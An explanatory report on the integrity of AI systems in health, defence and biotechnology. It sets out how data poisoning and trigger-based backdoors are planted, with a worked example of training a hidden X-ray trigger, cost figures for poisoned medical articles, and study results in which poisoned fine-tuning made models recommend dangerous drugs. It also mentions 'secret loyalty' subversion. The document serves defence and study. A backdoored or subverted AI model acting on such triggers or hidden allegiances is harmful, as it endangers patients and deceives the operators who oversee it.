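# Protecting AI systems in biotechnology, defence and health against unauthorised changes to their data and behaviour

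## What can be altered in an AI system, and why it matters in medicine, defence and biotechnology

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical images, identify vehicles and buildings in satellite and drone pictures, and propose new proteins for drug research. Each system relies on a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. An attacker who changes the examples, or the numbers computed from them during training, can change what the system does without altering its code, its screens or most of its answers. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, those numbers or the system's behaviour without authorisation. Protecting integrity is an old task in computer security, but AI makes it harder because people cannot determine how a model will behave by inspecting its parts.

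### How a model is trained, fine-tuned and run

To build a model that reads chest X-rays, a developer collects many images, each with a label from a radiologist, such as "nodule" or "no nodule". The model's outputs depend on numbers called weights, which start at arbitrary values. A training program feeds in an image and compares the model's score with the label. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After many passes through the images, the weights settle at values that give mostly correct scores, and the developer saves them to a file. An image model of this kind typically has millions of weights, while a large language model, which learns from text and generates it, has billions.

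Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights again. A supplier might fine-tune a general X-ray model on images from one manufacturer's machines. The model usually doesn't learn while it is running. A computer loads the weights into memory, passes a new image through them and sends the score to the software that displays it. When language models run, they often also receive standing instructions from the operator, which define the task, and material from a reference database, such as a hospital's prescribing guidelines. The software looks up this material and places it beside the user's question.

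Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, divide an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. They assume that the system is periodically fine-tuned on records from its daily operation, so someone who can reach only the daily inputs may still influence the weights of the next version. The table follows their division and adds firmware, the low-level software inside hardware components.

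| Stage | Part open to alteration | What a change there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Images, texts and labels; the training program | The model learns something false, or something extra, and every copy inherits it |
| Fine-tuning | The smaller data set; the weights it starts from | New behaviour appears in a model that had already passed its tests |
| Storage and delivery | The weights file; code that comes with it | A different model takes the place of the approved one, or hostile code runs when a computer opens the file |
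| Operation | Standing instructions | The task or its limits change while the weights stay the same |
| Operation | Reference databases | A sound model gives answers from false material |
| Operation | Memory and firmware | The weights in use differ from those in the file, or the machine misreports what it is running |

These changes differ in how long they last and where they leave a trace. An operator can undo an altered instruction by restoring the old text, whereas poisoned training data may require retraining the model. A fault in memory may disappear when the computer reloads the model, and an inspector who later checks the file on disk will find nothing wrong.

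### Integrity beside confidentiality and availability

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, so a thief who copies the X-ray model's weights breaches it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, so an outage on a Monday morning is a failure of availability. Integrity means that nobody has changed the information without authorisation, so an unauthorised change that makes the tool overlook certain tumours is a failure of integrity.

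*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that integrity gets too little attention compared with confidentiality and availability. Companies already work to prevent outages because they lose revenue and customers when systems go down. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a framework on preventing the theft of model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity that maps the threats and defines levels of defence. Their argument concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, but the imbalance probably also holds for the much narrower models that hospitals and armies also use. Staff notice an outage within minutes, but they can miss a wrong output because it has the same format as a right one.

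One technique can damage more than one of these properties. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort eleven types of attack by the harm they cause. They list induced memory faults under both confidentiality and integrity, because attackers can use them to leak a model or make it malfunction.

### Sabotage and subversion, and how they differ from theft and deception

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into two broad types: sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or slower, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because the model's scores on standard tests drop, but this is true only if someone keeps running the tests after installation.

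Subversion ranges more widely. The simplest form is a general slant, such as a language model favouring one government's view of events. Evaluators can find this by asking about the same subjects many times, because the slant shows everywhere. A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular input, the trigger, which can be a word, an image pattern or a circumstance. The most serious case Banerjee and Aarne describe is a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that the models of the time lacked the planning ability and situational awareness this requires, but thought later models might soon have both. A program that scores X-rays has neither, so the practical concerns for narrow medical or military models are sabotage and backdoors.

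An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights file, or by sending it a very large number of queries and building an imitation from the answers, a method that Kiribuchi and colleagues call model extraction. Theft doesn't change the original model, but it still matters for integrity because the attacker can study the copy at leisure and prepare other attacks.

In a deceptive input attack, which security researchers call evasion, the attacker changes what goes into the model and leaves the model itself unaltered. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) describes a chest X-ray with changes to its pixels too small for a clinician to see, which a model may score as benign although the tumour is visible in the image. A deceptive input exploits a weakness the model already had, whereas a trigger works because someone planted the response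 to it. Comparing the model with its approved version may therefore expose a planted backdoor, but it does not help against a deceptive input, which leaves the model unchanged.

### Why reading the code does not reveal a backdoor

Attackers usually create a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something they want. Suppose some of the X-rays in a training set carry a small mark in one corner and are all labelled "no nodule", whatever the lungs show. Training adjusts the weights to fit all the examples, so the model learns to detect nodules but also to report none when the mark is there.

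In a conventional program, a reviewer could in principle find the line that tests for the mark, but a neural network, the type of model at issue here, has no such line. Its code multiplies, adds and passes the results on, and is the same in a sound model and a backdoored one. The two models differ in the values of their weights, usually a great many of them. Banerjee and Aarne likewise write that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoning becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace.

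Ordinary testing is little better at revealing the backdoor. If the mark appears on one scan in 10,000 and the model misreads every one of those, its accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. The mark may not appear in the developer's test images at all, in which case the measured accuracy does not change. An attacker can also make the backdoor depend on two triggers together, one of which never occurs in the developer's laboratory.

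Researchers who study backdoors report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's intended output. If the model outputs "no nodule" for 95 of 100 marked scans that do show one, the rate is 95%. A model with a high attack success rate can still perform very well on inputs without the trigger.

### Hashes, signatures and the other basic checks

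A hash is a short value that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one bit of a model's weights file will, in practice, change its hash. A hospital that recorded the hash of the approved model can compute it again before each start and compare the two. However, an intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace the stored hash. Suppliers therefore add a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows the holder of a private key approved a particular file or hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody can forge it without the private key. Banerjee and Aarne regard signed weights, verified at each stage of development, as the most promising defence against an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it in.

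Neither check can detect changes made before approval. If the poisoning happened earlier, the supplier unknowingly signs a backdoored model, and every later comparison succeeds. Defenders therefore also want provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it.

A matching file also doesn't prove what a machine is currently running. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement, often produced by hardware, of what software or model is loaded. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to stop the rest of the machine from reading or altering its contents.

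Other checks test the system's behaviour. In a known-answer test, the operator periodically reruns a fixed input with a recorded correct output to see whether the system has changed. Detectors of altered data or models give each case a suspicion score, and researchers summarise their quality with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. If a check fails, the system needs to enter a safe state, chosen to cause the least harm when users can no longer trust the system. For an X-ray tool, this could mean switching it off and letting radiologists read the images without it, but switching off a system during a military operation may itself cause deaths.

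### Three examples: chest scans, military targets and proteins

AI tools for chest X-rays are already available in half of the hospital trusts of England's National Health Service (NHS). *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, a UK government announcement of June 2026, reports that these tools have helped over 4 million patients get a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear. An undetected change could make such a tool miss more small tumours on all X-rays, or miss them only on X-rays with a certain mark. Radiologists are best placed to notice, because they still read the X-rays themselves and use the tool as a "second pair of eyes". If it began to miss obvious disease, they would probably notice within days.

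A slight decline is harder to notice. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool about one film sees an ordinary error, and the pattern shows only if someone counts disagreements over thousands of films. Otherwise the evidence comes months or years later, when patients return with advanced disease, and someone still has to connect their cases with the software. Few tools have a record of patient outcomes to compare against. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and studies of three had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

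The American armed forces use the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines intelligence from many sources and marks possible targets. A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The system's image models learned to recognise targets from millions of labelled pictures. On the operator's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*).

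None of these accounts reports tampering with Maven, but they make it fairly clear what a silent change to such a system could do. It could put a yellow box around a civilian lorry, remove a blue outline, or leave an enemy vehicle unmarked whenever a certain pattern is on its roof. The last case is much like Banerjee and Aarne's example of a drone that works normally until it detects a visual marker and then fails to engage.

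Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Human review is a safeguard against false targets if reviewers have time to look, but time is short. Tom's Hardware relays an official's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and Harper reports that 13,000 targets were struck in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Review is a much weaker safeguard against omissions, because a vehicle the system misses has no detection box for anyone to review. Radar or a second sensor might quickly reveal the missed vehicle. Otherwise, commanders might learn of it when it attacks, and attribute the miss to camouflage.

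A **protein-design model** takes a description of what a protein should do, such as bind to a certain virus, and returns a sequence of amino acids for a laboratory to make and test. Good figures on the use of design models alone are scarce. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Abrishami finds that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using language models. Slightly more acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Actual use is probably higher, since authors do not always mention their software.

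Sabotage here would produce proteins that fold badly or bind weakly. Subversion could be subtler. A model might produce designs that pass the first laboratory test but carry a defect that shows only in later ones, or it might lose its safeguards against dangerous sequences. Laboratory scientists would be the ones to notice, but only late. In R&D World's *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom*, Stef van Grieken, who runs the protein-engineering company Cradle, contrasts software, which can be tested and fail within minutes, with drug development, where laboratory work takes far longer and costs more. The wait for laboratory testing may also be growing. In a survey of more than 600 scientists, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found reports of a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI outputs.

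Even a run of bad results would not be clear evidence of tampering, because sound design models also produce many proteins that fail. A known-answer test would be faster, normally taking minutes. The laboratory repeats an old design request with the same settings and random starting value, then compares the new sequence with the one on file. This would reveal a swapped or degraded model, but it would miss a backdoor unless the old request happened to contain its trigger.

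## How poisoned training data changes a model

A training program treats every example as correct, whoever supplied it. An attacker who adds a few hundred examples to the data can therefore teach the model something false through the same process that teaches it to read X-rays.

### How a few examples create a backdoor

Take the chest X-ray model again, with a small mark in the corner of some images as the trigger. A much simplified version of the model computes a score

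s = a + v × t

where a is the evidence of a nodule in the lungs, t is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it is not, and v is the weight for the mark, which starts at 0. The probability of a nodule is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 4 means about 98% and a score of 0 means 50%. After each image, training changes v by

−η × (p − y) × t

where y is 1 if the label reads "nodule" and 0 if it reads "no nodule", and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of each step.

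On an unmarked X-ray t is 0, so only marked images change v. Suppose the attacker's marked images show clear nodules (a = 4) under the label "no nodule", and η is 0.05. Each exposure to one of these images lowers v a little. After about 100 exposures, the model's predicted probability of a nodule in such an image falls to 50%, and after about 300 it falls to roughly 10%. These numbers are the same whether the training set also contains ten thousand unmarked X-rays or ten million.

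The poisoned images also lower a, because they show nodules but are labelled as having none. But the clean X-rays with nodules raise a again, and there are far more of them, so the model still finds nodules in unmarked images and its test scores don't drop. A real network spreads its response to the mark over many weights that also have other uses, so later training on clean data can gradually weaken the backdoor.

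Attackers find it harder to plant an error that appears without a trigger. If an attacker wants the model to miss a certain tumour on every X-ray, each clean example of that tumour shifts the weights in the opposite direction to the poisoned examples, and the outcome depends on the balance between the two. The attack is most likely to succeed on a subject that the clean data rarely cover.

### Wrong labels, altered images and false text

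The simplest form of poisoning is putting false labels on genuine pictures, such as marking tanks in drone footage as lorries. A second expert who relabels the pictures will find the errors, but relabelling all of them is expensive, and checking a small sample will probably miss the errors. If 250 of a million pictures have false labels, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 22% chance of including at least one.

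Relabelling doesn't help if the attacker leaves the labels correct and alters the images. A correct label normally teaches the model little, because p is already close to y and the weights barely move. The attacker gets round this by changing the pixels of a benign image so that it resembles a malignant one to the model but still looks benign to any radiologist. The model then learns to associate features of malignant disease with the label "benign". Gerhart and Iyangar give the example of Nightshade, which changes image textures in ways they say clinicians cannot perceive, and they warn that such images also pass standard validation checks. If the hospital kept the original files from the scanner, comparing them with the training images would expose the change. Software filters can also look for statistical oddities across a training set, and *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering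 for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) combines two such filters for medical images.

False text can poison a language model without being labelled. The model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so a sentence that recommends the wrong drug supplies both the input and the wrong answer to predict. Someone who knows medicine would have to read the sentence to spot the error, and training sets run to billions of words.

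### False medical articles in a public training set

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack of this kind on The Pile, a large public collection of text that many developers have used. They first looked for the parts an outsider could have corrupted. Most of the medical terms came from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, which they classed as stable because people vet its content. A substantial share came from Common Crawl, a collection of unvetted web pages. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, adds that an attacker could hide a false article in a page's code, so that visitors would not see it but a program gathering training text would still collect it.

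The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes how the team used a commercial language model to write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. They then trained a clean model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) and six poisoned versions, in which false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. They used larger models, with 4 billion parameters and 104.7 billion training tokens, to test much lower rates of poisoning. To measure harm, people read hundreds of passages that the clean and poisoned models had written about medical conditions and treatments, and judged which could injure a patient.

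The lowest poisoning rate that produced a statistically significant rise in harmful passages was 0.001% of training tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.05 million tokens, or 1,750 articles, which would have cost less than $4 at the price the team paid. "Statistically significant" means that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, not that most of the model's answers were harmful.

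The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on two standard tests of general language ability and five standard sets of medical questions, including questions from licensing examinations. One reason is probably that the questions range over all of medicine, while the false articles dealt with a limited list of topics. The format matters too, because a model can pick the right option from a list and still write something dangerous when it continues a sentence freely. The scores may also have had almost no room to fall, because models this small probably do little better than guessing on licensing questions. A larger model would be a fairer test of whether medical benchmarks can miss this kind of damage.

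The team also tried three common remedies on already poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied relevant abstracts from a database of 23 million, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful passages. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a finished medical assistant.

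### Checking answers against a graph of medical facts

Because the benchmarks did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, Alber and colleagues checked each answer as the model produced it. They compared the answers with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relationship, such as a drug and a disease joined by "may treat". The graph held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships, which software had extracted from PubMed.

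The check has three steps. First, a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) breaks the answer into statements in the same form as the relationships in the graph. A second, smaller model then matches each term to the nearest concept in the graph, so "lung cancer" is matched to "lung carcinoma". Finally, the program looks up whether the graph contains that relationship between those concepts, and flags the statement as suspect if it does not. The team had to add a rule for negatives because the program otherwise read "does not treat" as "treats".

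The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Together with the published accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 72% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, the 80.3% figure would be lower in a test with a smaller share of harmful passages.

In a hospital, nearly all answers would be harmless. If 10 answers in 1,000 were dangerous, the same check would catch about 9 and raise about 560 false alarms, and staff would soon stop reading the warnings. Harmless answers from a better model might contain fewer doubtful statements and so trigger fewer alarms, but the check would still flag true statements about new treatments, because they are missing from the graph. The check seems more useful for a narrow job, such as checking drug interactions against a complete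 and current list, than as a general filter.

### Why a fixed number of documents matters more than a percentage

Alber and colleagues expressed their dose as a share of the training data, as was usual. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this share is what matters. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text.

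The backdoor was simple. The model was meant to produce gibberish when a made-up keyword appeared in the prompt and to write normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text is already visibly damaged when perplexity rises by 50. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents were enough to raise perplexity after the keyword by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents failed in every case.

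The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of its training text. The table repeats this calculation for each model size. Its last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if success required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, the rate in an earlier study that Souly and colleagues cite.

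| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data, a bigger training set is safer because the attacker has to write more documents. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger set loses that advantage and gives the attacker more places to put them. A developer should then judge a filter by how many poisoned documents get through, as well as by the percentage it removes. A filter that removes 99% of them would defeat an attacker who planted 250, but an attacker who planted 25,000 would still get 250 through.

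Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They further trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The model's scores on standard language tests hardly changed. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate.

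It is less certain how widely these results apply. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, whereas many behaviours that are more dangerous show only after fine-tuning. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safeguards. The backdoors planted in early training also did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. This suggests some protection for finished products, but Souly and colleagues note that other researchers, working with larger models and a different kind of later training, found that backdoors persisted.

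Anthropic also argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. It says attackers struggle mainly to get any text into a training set, and one who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer. Defenders act after the attacker and can inspect the data. This argument has some merit, but getting text in may not be so hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would corrupt about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data.

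The fixed count may not hold for false medical facts. The gibberish keyword appeared nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text did not contradict it. A false claim about a common drug competes with every true sentence about that drug, and a larger training set contains more of those. Alber and colleagues did not test whether the number of false articles must grow with the data, but for common subjects it probably must, at least to some extent. For a rarely mentioned medicine, a few hundred false articles might outnumber the accurate ones.

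### Poisoned fine-tuning of medical models

Hospitals and suppliers rarely train language models from scratch. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), a case study on breast cancer, notes that clinical researchers often start from shared models that others trained, so they inherit whatever those models learned. Fine-tuning then gives an attacker a second opportunity to poison the data, using a much smaller data set.

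In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used summaries of 1,200 real discharge notes from an American hospital, 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. For each patient, they produced a sound answer and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, ordered needless scans, and added ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin, which together raise the risk of bleeding. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI.

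| Share of test patients for whom GPT-4o recommended | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The other models, including freely downloadable ones with up to 70 billion parameters, shifted in the same way. Newer models were no more resistant than older ones. The poisoned models also produced fluent medical explanations for their bad advice. Their recommendations included ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

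Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoning had little effect on scores in standard medical tests, but their figures are mixed. The model they poisoned on drugs scored 80.2% on one set of examination questions, against 80.8% for its clean counterpart. On questions about research papers, it fell from 67.7% to 61.2%, about three times what chance variation would explain. A tester who had both models might have noticed the drop, but a hospital has only the model it bought, and a score of 61.2% on its own does not suggest tampering.

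Bad advice is not clear evidence of poisoning unless someone knows how the model behaved before. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every test patient, while Llama-2 70B, a free model from Meta, recommended it for only 8%. A low rate might mean the model was poisoned or just that it is cautious. A hospital could tell which by comparing the current rate with one it recorded on the day it approved the model.

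Yang and colleagues needed far more poisoned data than the few hundred documents that sufficed for Souly and colleagues. Harmful answers grew more frequent as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning set rose. For CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were harmful, and for the vaccine it was still rising beyond that. Yang and colleagues attribute the need for so much data to the complexity of the medical tasks, but the absence of a trigger explains it at least as well. Their clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same questions about the same kind of patient, so the clean examples counteracted the poisoned ones. An attacker who added a trigger might need far fewer examples, but the model would then misbehave only when the trigger appeared. A model that advises most patients against vaccination is a serious danger, but an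 ordinary audit of its recommendations would detect the problem.

### Medical images and other clinical systems

The experiments by Alber, Souly and Yang all concern language models. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies that also cover other kinds of system. They report that 100 to 500 poisoned images gave attack success rates of 70% to 95% against networks that read medical images, in training sets of 10,000 to a million images. For programs that learn by trial and error to schedule operating rooms or other work, 150 to 300 poisoned episodes gave success rates of 65% to 80%.

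One proposed explanation for why so few poisoned images can change a model is that the model sees each of them several times. Training usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images give 750 to 1,250 exposures, however many clean images surround them. However, the evidence comes from laboratory studies, and none of the figures comes from a system in clinical use. Many of the image studies used standard collections of everyday photographs, and only some used medical scans.

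The review also considers federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model together without sharing patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. If 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 images each, 250 poisoned images at one hospital make up 0.025% of the total. Nobody outside that hospital can inspect the images. The server can reject changes that differ sharply from the rest, but the reviewed studies describe attackers who keep their changes within the normal range.

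Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning, and longer where privacy rules stop investigators from comparing patients across institutions. They say these figures are expert judgements based on eight hypothetical attacks. The estimates are plausible for a backdoor that affects a small group of patients, since its errors would look like the uneven performance that medical AI already shows. A year seems too long for a model as blatantly altered as the ones Yang and colleagues produced.

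None of this work tested target-recognition or protein-design models. The findings probably apply more directly to target recognition, because those models learn from labelled pictures much as medical image models do, and a pattern painted on a vehicle roof can serve as a trigger just as a mark on an X-ray can. The effect on protein models is harder to judge. A false database entry might pair a real sequence with a function it lacks. Many correct entries would contradict it in a well-studied protein family, but in a family with only a handful of known members, a few false entries could make up most of the training data for that family.

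## Protecting training data: records of origin, signatures and screening

A developer can stop poisoned examples before training by controlling who supplies and changes the data, and by searching the data for examples that do not belong. *AI Data Security* (2025) gives official advice on both. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI and the cyber security agencies of the United States (CISA), Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

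The agencies describe three risks. Data from outside suppliers may already be false or poisoned when it arrives. An attacker may modify the data to corrupt what the model learns. The data may also drift without any attacker, as when a hospital replaces its scanners and the new images look slightly different, making the model less accurate. The agencies suggest that gradual change usually means drift, while abrupt change suggests tampering. This distinction may help detect crude sabotage, but not a backdoor, which barely changes the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

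### From the source to the training run

Suppose a company is assembling 100,000 chest X-rays from several hospitals, each with a radiologist's label. It first checks which hospital took each image, who labelled it, and who handled it in between. The agencies advise buyers to consider asking suppliers for a formal certificate that the data contain no known compromised material.

The company then saves its own copy of every file and computes a hash for each. The hash has to cover the label as well as the image, or someone could change the labels unnoticed. Hashing the full list of hashes gives one short value for the whole set, and changing any pixel or label changes that value.

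Someone at the company signs this first version, and anyone who later revises the data signs the revision. If an engineer crops an image, the cropped image becomes a new entry with a note of the change, and the original stays. The agencies recommend signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

The entries go into a log that people can add to but not edit. One common design links each entry to the one before it:

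hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is the hash function and hₙ is the value stored with entry n. Anyone who alters entry 40 changes h₄₀ and every value after it. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute all of them, so the company should also give the latest value to someone outside the company, such as a customer.

Finally, the company restricts who may write to the store. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using hardware that can record data only once and requiring more than one person to approve any change, so that a single stolen password is not enough to make one. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. The agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database if the check fails.

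These records are also useful after a failure. If the company learns two years later that someone had tampered with one hospital's labels, it can use the log to identify which images to remove and which models to retrain. Without the log, it might have to discard the whole collection.

The agencies list ten measures in all. The last column of the table gives the property that each one mainly protects.

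| Measure | What it involves | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Authoritative suppliers; a signed log of changes | Integrity |
| 2. Checks in storage and transport | Hashes that reveal alterations | Integrity |
| 3. Digital signatures | A signature on the original and each revision | Integrity |
| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Protected computing areas; no automatic trust between machines | Both |
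| 5. Classification and access controls | Limits on who can reach which data | Both |
| 6. Encryption | Unreadable data without the key | Confidentiality |
| 7. Secure storage | Devices that meet a government standard | Confidentiality |
| 8. Privacy techniques | Masked records, added noise, or training without pooling data | Confidentiality |
| 9. Secure deletion | Proper erasure of old drives | Confidentiality |
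| 10. Risk assessment | Regular review of all of the above | Both |

An organisation could carry out measures 6 to 9 perfectly and still train on poisoned data.

### Web content that changes after someone lists it

To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, the publishers of many large image collections release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. A picture may have changed since the publisher listed it. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, a new owner can put different pictures at the old addresses.

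Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten web-scale image collections. In each, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images, or 40,000 in a collection of 400 million, for no more than $60 a year. The team did not alter the public data, but replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of one collection and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of trials.

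A hash prevents this substitution. The publisher stores the hash of each picture beside its address, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the ten collections adopted such checks after the team contacted their maintainers. But the check works only if users run it and the hash covers the picture itself. Two older collections already had hashes, which almost none of the available download tools checked. Another had hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the pictures.

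Hash checks also reject harmless changes, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a collection of 408 million images again after nine months, about 183 million (45%) had changed. They found nothing malicious in a sample of the websites with changed images, so a strict hash check would have discarded all the changed images, apparently without stopping any attack. Some tools use a looser comparison that accepts resized images, but an attacker can design an image to pass it. A developer who can legally keep a copy of the images avoids the problem, and hospitals can normally keep copies of their own scans.

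The agencies recommend that sites such as Wikipedia, which publish copies of all their pages on a known schedule, copy the pages in random order or hold back new edits until someone has reviewed them. A general collection of web pages has no approved original to compare with, so the agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations not to use such data if they cannot check it.

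### Spectral signatures

Hashes cannot reveal poisoned examples that were already in the data when it was first hashed. To look for them, a developer can train a model on the suspect data and examine its internal representation of each example. For an image, this representation is the list of numbers that one of the model's later layers computes, and similar images usually have similar lists.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a score based on these lists. For every image with a given label, the program computes

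τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Here rᵢ is the representation of image i, and r̄ is the average representation of all images with the same label. The vector v is the top singular direction, the direction in which these representations vary most. The score is the squared distance between rᵢ and r̄, measured along v.

The method works because the trigger almost perfectly predicts the false label, so the network learns to respond to it strongly. This response separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. If 95 clean images lie at 0 along v and 5 poisoned images lie at 10, the average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25.

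Tran and colleagues proved that the screen can separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The left side is the squared distance between the averages of the two groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the share of the label's images that are poisoned. The averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the images are poisoned, and about 77σ apart if only 0.1% are. The screen may still work at smaller distances, but the proof does not guarantee it.

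The team tested the screen on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, removed the images with the highest scores and retrained the model. In the worst case in their main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. In most cases, ten or fewer remained.

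The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the program removes one and a half times that many images from each label. If the guess is 250 and there are ten labels, it discards 3,750 images, nearly all of them clean. In a medical collection, these would probably include many scans of rare conditions, because unusual images, like poisoned ones, tend to lie far from the average.

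The spectral screen can also fail completely if the network's internal representations of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of this kind, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The screen flagged 135 images in each trial, but in most trials none of them was poisoned.

### Activation clustering

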